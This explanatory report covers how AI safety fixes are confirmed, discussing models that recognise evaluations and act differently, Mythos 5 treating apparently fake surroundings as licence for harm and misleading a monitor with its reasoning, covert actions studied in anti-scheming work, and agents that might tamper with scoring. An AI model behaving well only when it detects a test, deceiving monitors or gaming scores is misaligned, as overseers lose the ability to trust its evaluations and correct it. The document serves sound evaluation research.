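Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic chose between two candidates. It trained one with a few early alignment environments, and the other without them and with a penalty for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse in the audits, but by no more than the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing those environments a mistake and says it probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

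The winner's curse had little to do with this, because there were only two candidates and Anthropic chose between them mainly on usability. The safety audit served as a gate, and the second version passed because its decline was within the noise. As with Chen and colleagues' capability gate, passing did not rule out a real decline. The audit also left out the conditions where the alignment environments would probably have mattered most.

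### When a model recognises the test

An audit can predict how a model will behave in ordinary use only if the model behaves much the same way during the audit. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) points out that a model may follow one policy under evaluation and another in deployment, even when the tasks look identical. To do that, the model must be able to tell which situation it is in.

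How often a model mentions being tested is a poor measure of whether it can recognize a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), by Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute of Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. When the institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Without prompting, however, it mentioned being tested only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. The gate in Chen and colleagues' joint searches checked only for visible signs of recognition, so it could have missed a change like this.

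Examining a model's internal activity doesn't yet reliably show whether it recognises a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention the test in its reasoning. They then tried three families of methods for detecting this recognition from the model's internal activity. None did consistently better than chance, even though the model relied on fairly obvious cues.

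Models also seem to recognise ordinary safety tests easily. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising a test roughly 100 to 1,000 times more often in traditional alignment evaluations than in real use. In simulated deployments, the rate was much closer to that in real use.

Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where it seemed to suspect a test and 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, and in one case a model decided that the evaluators probably wanted the unsafe action and took it. Donnelly and colleagues also cite experiments on open models in which adding or removing test-aware reasoning had at most small effects. Researchers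 may disagree partly because they are measuring different things. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models and found that the term "evaluation awareness" covers at least three weakly related traits.

The usual worry is that a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, which makes an audit too reassuring. In Anthropic's incidents, however, Mythos 5 seemed to treat the belief that its surroundings were fake as permission to do harm. An obviously artificial audit could exaggerate the danger of such a model, and the model could do harm in real use if it mistakenly believed its surroundings were fake.

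### How far recognition could explain a safer score

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a study of anti-scheming training, which is meant to stop models from taking covert actions that they hide from the people they work for. On tests not used in the training, the trained models took covert actions less often.

*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that the models often referred to being evaluated, and that when researchers edited the models' written reasoning to remove this awareness, misbehaviour reliably increased. At least some of the good behaviour on the unseen tests therefore depended on recognising them, so the improvement on those tests is weaker evidence that the training generalised than it would normally be.

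To see how much recognition could explain in principle, let r be the share of tests that a model recognises. Its measured rate of covert actions is then

measured rate = r × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − r) × (rate when it doesn't).

Suppose a model acts covertly in 5% of the tests it recognises and 40% of those it doesn't. If training raises the share of tests it recognises from 30% to 90% and changes nothing else, the measured rate of covert action falls from 29.5% to 8.5%. The model would be no safer in real use, where it would rarely be facing a test. New tests would not expose the problem if the model recognised those too.

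However, recognition alone could not push the rate below 5% in this example. A fall to 1% would mean the training had also changed how the model behaves. Researchers can find out how much of a fall is real by comparing the trained and untrained models in tests that neither recognises. Editing the written reasoning only approximates this, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it does.

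A search can make the problem worse by choosing fixes that work only when the model recognises a test. Suppose an untrained model misbehaves 40% of the time, whether or not it recognises a test. Fix A cuts this to 20% in both cases. Fix B cuts it to 5% when the model recognises a test and does nothing otherwise.

| Share of tests recognised | Fix A's measured failures | Fix B's measured failures |
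|---|---|---|
| 0%, as in real use | 20% | 40% |
| 30% | 20% | 29.5% |
| 57% | 20% | 20% |
| 80% | 20% | 12% |

Once the model recognises more than 57% of the tests, the search is more likely to select the fix that does nothing in real use. Neither the agents nor the model has to intend this. With 150 candidates, a few like Fix B are enough, and more test items of the same kind would make the search more certain to choose one. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common interventions can similarly hide misalignment behind contextual triggers, so that it appears only in certain situations.

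### Misleading assessments without sabotage

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns about convincing but mistaken research, which extends the worry from single tests to a developer's whole case for safety. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving set aside the possibility that the AI agents doing the research are secretly working against their developers, so the warning doesn't depend on sabotage.

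Developers can't safely release a dangerous model to observe its behaviour, so people must judge how well proxies such as honesty tests predict it. People are systematically bad at some of these judgements, and agents trained on human approval will learn those mistakes. Because reviewers catch the errors they can see, most of the remaining errors are invisible to them. This is much like the winner's curse, except that selection is based on a reviewer's approval instead of a benchmark score.

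Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. In one example from the paper, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal a test's purpose to the model taking it.

The errors can also arise when somebody combines the evidence, even if no single paper contains a mistake. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to 0.1%. But suppose all ten rest on one theory of how models behave, which has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the papers would look just as reassuring for a scheming model as for one that isn't scheming. Allowing for that possibility, the probability is about 9%.

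Anthropic's experience supports parts of this argument. Its July report relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. These human errors show that such judgements go wrong, but not that automation makes them worse. A test of one of Anthropic's AI monitors gives more direct evidence about automation. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because the model's false account of its situation misled the monitor too. It flagged about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning.

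The argument is more speculative about the future. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many errors in current AI research are relatively easy to catch, and their case depends on errors becoming harder to catch as agents take on harder tasks.

### Where tests fixed in advance are enough

Chen and colleagues reply that tests set in advance show whether their fixes work. This is sound for a narrow question, such as whether a fix reduces compliance with a known type of jailbreak. An agent can't raise its score on such a test by writing a persuasive paper, and other researchers can run the frozen fix on new items to see whether the result holds.

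The reply fails when nobody has written the right test. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark. They also say that harder failures may appear only when an agent works for days. Their main audits lasted up to five turns, whereas the Mythos 5 incident ran to almost 1,900 actions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends continuing to monitor models after release, because some faults may emerge only in situations unlike those in training.

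Developers can also lack the right test for a fault they already know about. Biased reasoning and recklessness both had names and published examples before the incidents, but Anthropic had no test that combined them with a long, impossible task and unclear signs of whether the situation was real. Developers have to judge whether their tests cover the conditions that matter, and Bowkis and colleagues expect people to get this kind of judgement wrong.

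Chen and colleagues propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly found failure into a realistic test that a model would struggle to recognise as a test. Anthropic did something similar by hand after its incidents. The tool would extend this approach to more failures, but only after somebody had found the first examples. A fix that passes such a test may still not last. Anthropic says the researchers did not check whether their improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

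## Designing a confirmation test for a selected countermeasure

To find out whether a selected fix works as well as its search score suggested, a developer needs tests that the search never used and rules written before anyone sees the results. The developer still can't test for faults that nobody has imagined. The following example uses an invented team to show the process from the end of a search to a decision.

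The team has tried 150 fixes for deception on a 200-item benchmark. The untrained model is honest on 50% of items, and the average fix raised that by 8 points. The three finalists, A, B and C, raised it by 26, 24 and 22 points. The spread of scores in the search log gives a shrinkage factor of 0.75, so the best estimates of their true gains are 21.5, 20 and 18.5 points. The team therefore plans its test for a fix with a true gain of 20 points.

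### Logging, freezing and retraining

The team can make those estimates only because it logged every attempt, including crashed runs, abandoned versions and re-runs with a new random seed.

Before anyone opens the confirmation test, the team writes down and freezes:

- the code and training data for each finalist
- the random seeds for five new training runs of each finalist
- the grader, its instructions and the settings for sampling answers
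- the rules for passing, including the limits on side effects
- what to do about crashed runs and missing answers

Chen and colleagues used a similar lock during their searches. Approval applied only to the exact code the monitor had read, so any edit required a new approval, and the evaluator did not score unapproved code. The researchers also warn that an agent more strongly driven by reward than theirs could overfit held-out data, cherry-pick runs or tamper with the scoring. Someone outside the search should therefore keep control of the test and run it.

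Each finalist needs new training runs because its search score came from a single run. The team judges each method by the average of all five new runs. It also names the model from the first new run in advance as the one it would release, so that it can't pick the luckiest. That model could be a few points better or worse than the average.

A run that collapses during training still counts, because it shows how reliable the method is. If the team dropped such runs after seeing them, the average of the remaining runs would be too high.

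### How many items a useful gain requires

A 1-point gain wouldn't justify adopting a fix, so the team has to decide on the smallest gain that would, and it chooses 10 points. This threshold is a judgment that depends on how much harm the remaining lies would do and on the downsides of the fix.

A finalist passes only if the lower confidence bound on its gain is above 10 points:

measured gain − z × SE > 10 points.

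SE is the standard error of the measured gain, and z controls the chance that a fix with a true gain of 10 points or less will pass. For one finalist, a z of 1.645 would limit that chance to 5%. With three finalists, the Bonferroni adjustment divides the 5% by three, which limits the chance for each finalist to 1.67% and raises z to 2.13.

The team also wants a fix with a true gain of 20 points to pass 80% of the time. Measured gains fall no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true gain 80% of the time, so the pass mark has to be 0.84 standard errors below 20:

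20 − 10 = (2.13 + 0.84) × SE, which gives SE = 3.37 points.

Some of this error comes from training and some from the choice of items. Suppose earlier repeat runs showed that models trained by the same method differ in true honesty with a standard deviation of 3 points. Averaging five runs divides that variance by five. Each item adds a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 for the untrained model and 0.7 × 0.3 for a model that is honest 70% of the time. With n items,

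0.0337² = 0.03² / 5 + (0.25 + 0.21) / n.

This gives about 480 items, which the team rounds up to 500. The standard error is then 3.3 points, and a finalist needs a measured gain of at least 17.1 points to pass.

The formula treats the two models' scores as independent, but both models answer the same items, so the real error will usually be somewhat smaller. The formula also treats the 3-point variation between runs as known. If that figure came from only a few runs, the team should use a larger z.

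Training each finalist five times instead of once makes a fix that works much more likely to pass. With one run per finalist, a fix that truly gains 20 points would pass only 59% of the time.

If the team had planned around A's raw search gain of 26 points, the formula would have given about 160 items, and a fix with a true gain of 20 points would have passed only 37% of the time.

Confirming a fix that is only slightly better than the minimum takes many training runs. For a true gain of 12 points, the standard error would have to be below 0.7 points, so the team would need at least 20 training runs for each finalist, however many items the test had.

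### Limiting the loss of capability

For capability, the team has to show that any loss is small, which takes more than finding no statistically significant drop.

Suppose the untrained model gets 80% of general-knowledge questions right and the team will accept a loss of up to 5 points. A fix passes if the upper bound on its loss is below 5:

measured loss + 1.645 × SE < 5 points.

If the true loss is zero, the measured loss will be below 0.84 standard errors 80% of the time. For such a fix to pass 80% of the time, we therefore need

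5 = (1.645 + 0.84) × SE, which gives SE = 2.01 points.

Each model's score has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 / n, and the difference between them has twice that, so

n = 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.0201² ≈ 800 items per model.

With 800 items, a fix passes only if its measured loss is below about 1.7 points, whereas Chen and colleagues' gate passed fixes with losses of 10 points or more.

The stricter gate will also reject some acceptable fixes. A fix with a true loss of 2 points is within the limit but would pass less than half the time. Raising its pass rate to 80% would take about 2,300 items.

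The figure of 800 items is for one finalist. If the team wants at most a 5% chance of approving any finalist that breaks the limit, it again has to use 1.67% for each finalist, which takes about 1,130 items, rounded up to 1,200. Adding more gates doesn't require a further adjustment, because a finalist must pass every gate, including the one for any limit it breaks.

The team could use fewer questions by comparing the models question by question. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to the difference between their scores. If the models disagree on only 10% of the questions, testing one finalist would take about 250 questions instead of 800.

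Each extra requirement also makes it harder for a good fix to pass. A fix that gains 20 points on honesty and loses no capability has roughly an 80% chance of passing each test. If the errors are independent, it passes both about two thirds of the time.

### When failures are rare

An average gain in honesty is weak evidence about rare but serious lies, such as a model falsifying a safety record. For these, the team wants an upper limit on the failure rate.

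If each trial has a probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three.

| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
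| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If a countermeasure has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. With three finalists, the Bonferroni adjustment raises the bound for no failures to about 4.1/n, so the team would need about 4,100 trials per finalist, all without a failure, to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

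The trials also have to be independent. If the team runs 30 scenarios 100 times each, it gets 3,000 conversations but tests only 30 situations. If the fault depends mostly on the situation, 3,000 conversations without the fault can't rule out that it would appear in up to 10% of other situations.

The grader matters as well. If it notices only half of the serious lies, the bound doubles to 6/n.

Ordinary sampling works poorly for very rare faults. If misconduct occurred at the rate of Anthropic's first three cybersecurity incidents, an audit would need about 70,000 similar runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Scenarios built to provoke a fault need far fewer runs, but their failure rate doesn't show how often the fault would occur in ordinary use.

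### Opening the test once

The team now runs the untrained model and all the retrained finalists on the 500 sealed items. It also tests each finalist's first run for capability. Suppose these are the results.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in the search | 26 | 24 | 22 |
| Estimate after shrinkage | 21.5 | 20 | 18.5 |
| Gain in the confirmation test | 16.4 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
| Lower bound on the gain (must exceed 10) | 9.3 | 12.1 | 10.9 |
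| Measured loss of capability | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Upper bound on the loss (must be below 5) | 3.7 | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| Result | Fails | Passes | Fails |

The candidate that scored highest in the search fails on safety, and C fails the capability gate. The team can therefore go ahead with B, whose gain is probably at least 12.1 points on items like these. The estimated gain of 19.2 points is likely to be slightly too high because B had to score well to pass, but the Bonferroni adjustment keeps the lower bound of 12.1 valid.

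If two finalists had passed, the same adjustment would have let the team choose either.

### What happens to the test after a failure

Fix A missed the pass mark by less than a point. The team can add another 500 items and analyze the results again only if it planned the second analysis and used a stricter pass mark to allow for it. Adding items whenever a result disappoints gives weak fixes a second chance to pass. For a single finalist whose true gain is exactly the minimum, testing at the 5% level after half the items and again after all of them raises the chance of a false pass to about 8%.

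It can safely do the opposite and drop a finalist that looks hopeless halfway through, because giving up early never creates a false pass.

If all three finalists had failed, the 500 items would have become validation data. The team could have read the failed conversations, worked out what went wrong and used the items to develop better fixes. But it would have needed another sealed set to certify a revised fix, because the original items had helped to shape it. Ideally, the team would have prepared that set before the first test, so that the failures couldn't influence which questions went into it.

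Unlimited retries are unsafe even if each round uses fresh items. If every round has a 5% chance of approving a fix that isn't good enough, ten rounds have about a 40% chance of approving at least one. The team could keep the total chance to at most 5% by allowing 2.5% for the first round, 1.25% for the second, and halving the allowance each round after that. It should also report the failed rounds, because they suggest the search may not be finding good fixes.

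### What different kinds of fresh evidence rule out

B has passed a test on new items, which is the weakest kind of fresh evidence and the easiest to collect. The table lists the kinds of fresh evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Fresh evidence | What it helps to rule out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New items of the same kind | Luck in the search scores | The fix suits only this kind of item |
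| New benchmarks | A fix fitted to one format or source | All the benchmarks may use a grader with the same flaw |
| Another grader | A fix that pleases the first grader | Both graders may have the same blind spot |
| The model to be deployed | A fix that works only on the test model | Later training may undo it |
| Further training | A fix that later training removes | Users may create situations that no test included |
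| Staged use with monitoring | Frequent failures in real use | Rare, delayed or undetected failures |

The order is only a guide. For a failure as hard to define as deception, a second grader may be more informative than another benchmark. The strongest second grader would be a group of people who grade a random sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them.

It's usually better to test the selected countermeasure on new benchmarks first, and then separately on the production model. If it works on the benchmarks but fails on the production model, the team knows to look for the cause in the change of model. Wen and colleagues' trial on Claude Sonnet 4 took both steps at once.

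For the further-training test, the team should give the fixed and unfixed models the same extra training. Otherwise it can't tell whether a change in honesty comes from losing the fix or from the new training. The team should also decide in advance how much of the gain has to remain.

Staged use means releasing the model to a small share of users and expanding only if it behaves well. This reduces the risk that a good result came from the model recognising a test. If monitors would detect half of all serious lies and find none in 30,000 independent conversations, the upper bound on the rate of such lies is 6/30,000, or one in 5,000. That result would be reassuring for ordinary mistakes, but staged use is not a suitable way to look for catastrophic ones.

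Monitoring also has practical problems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found no widely accepted standards for monitoring tools and few ways to share information about incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems* (2026).

Defences that pass fixed tests have often failed against attackers who adapt to them, so a fix for jailbreaks or prompt injection also needs testing by people or agents trying to break it.

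### A precedent from stroke research

Medical researchers have long had trouble with treatments that work in the laboratory and then fail. *Oxidative Stress and the Use of Antioxidants in Stroke* cites a 2006 review of 550 stroke drugs with reported benefits, only five of which had fully met the field's testing guidelines. *Feasibility of a Multi-Laboratory Model of Middle Cerebral Artery Thromboembolic Stroke* reports that no drug to protect the brain from stroke has succeeded in human trials, despite many promising animal studies.

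The US National Institutes of Health responded by funding the Stroke Preclinical Assessment Network, which tested five drugs and one mechanical procedure on rodents in six laboratories. *Methods for randomized, blinded, controlled evaluation of putative disease interventions* (Lamb, Nagarkatti and colleagues, 2026) describes how the network worked. It enrolled 2,615 animals over two and a half years.

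A coordinating centre that did none of the experiments assigned treatments at random and shipped the drugs in identical coded vials, so the surgeons didn't know which drug an animal was getting. The main measure was a test of how the animal turned in a corner 30 days after the stroke. The laboratories filmed it, and trained raters at other laboratories scored the videos without knowing the treatment. (The network couldn't disguise the mechanical procedure, which had its own control group.)

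The trial had four stages. After each of the first three, the statisticians compared every remaining treatment with its control group. They could stop testing a treatment if its result fell below a futility boundary or rose above an efficacy boundary, both calculated in advance. They considered an improvement of 50% worth finding and one of 6% or less too small to matter. They allowed a 5% chance of wrongly declaring any treatment effective and aimed for 90% power.

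| Stage | Treatments tested | Dropped afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | – |

Uric acid was the only candidate left at the end, and it crossed the efficacy boundary. However, Medical Xpress (2023) reported that it showed no benefit on the secondary measures and that the investigators wanted more animal studies before recommending human trials.

According to *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials*, a human trial had already found no overall benefit from uric acid in patients who also received a clot-dissolving drug. Uric acid seemed to help a subgroup of 45 patients whose clots doctors had removed mechanically, but the researchers picked out that subgroup after the trial, so the winner's curse may partly explain the result. The network's rodents had a kind of stroke that resembles mechanical clot removal, which makes the subgroup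 result more plausible. Researchers have planned a follow-up trial.

Animal and human results matched better for the drug natalizumab, which an earlier European trial tested on animals in several laboratories. *Multicentre translational Trial of Remote Ischaemic Conditioning in Acute Ischaemic Stroke (TRICS)* describes that trial's results as remarkably similar to those of a human trial of the same drug, which is encouraging, although it is only one case.

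An AI developer could copy much of the network's design. A separate group could hold the tests and hide the models' names from the graders, and the developer could drop weak finalists early under rules set in advance. The network also accounted for every animal it had assigned to a treatment, including those that died, and a developer should likewise account for training runs that crash.

The comparison is limited because peer reviewers chose the network's six treatments, whereas an AI team's three finalists are the highest scorers out of 150. The network therefore had less winner's curse to correct. It also used young, healthy mice in the first stage, added older, obese and hypertensive animals in the next two, and used healthy young rats in the last. This tested the treatments more broadly, but a difference between stages could come from the animals as well as from chance.

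The final analysis combined data from all four stages, including the results that had kept uric acid in the trial. The boundaries allowed for this when limiting false positives, but the estimated benefit could still be too high. A developer that wants an unbiased estimate should calculate it from the last stage alone. Blinding the people involved solved a problem for the network that it would only partly solve for AI, because AI models, unlike rodents, may behave better when they recognise a test.

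### What official guidance requires

The closest official guidance to this design appeared in July 2026. International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for outside evaluators from a group that includes the US, the UK, the EU and Japan. It recommends splitting test items into three separate sets:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, for trying things out by hand
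- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, for choosing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which evaluators use only for the final result

The network says that tuning on the items used for the final result is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. It recommends agreeing on the method before collecting data, using a power calculation to choose the number of items where possible, and recording which settings evaluators tried and discarded.

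The guide doesn't explain how to adjust for multiple comparisons. An evaluator could follow it, test three finalists on the evaluation set and report the best without correction. The network acknowledges that the guide's percentages are only a starting point. For a 200-item benchmark, 20–30% is 40 to 60 items for the final test, far fewer than the 500 in the example.

The network wrote the guide mainly for tests of what models can do. It leaves out attempts to break models' safeguards and tests of how models tend to behave. It therefore doesn't cover fixes for deception or jailbreaks, though its advice on splitting items applies to them just as well.

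The guide builds on AI 800-2, draft voluntary guidance that NIST released for comment in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run them, and analyse and report the results. A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, proposes statistical models that often measure the uncertainty in a benchmark score more precisely than current methods do.

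In July, NIST began offering tests on data that model developers can't see. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that the programme will start with models that process images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. A similar service for safety fixes would let developers test them on hidden data that somebody else controls.

Developers can voluntarily follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. According to the International Network, an appendix to the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) had proposed the same three standards and a fourth, portability.

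Internal validity means that the evidence supports the conclusion about the models tested, and external validity means that the result applies outside the test. A developer whose only evidence was the best of 150 search scores would have trouble showing either.

The code also requires developers to draw out a model's abilities properly during testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises this as using at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise both underperformance and deception by the model. In a confirmation test, developers would therefore try hard to make the model lie after applying the countermeasure, before concluding that it has become more honest.
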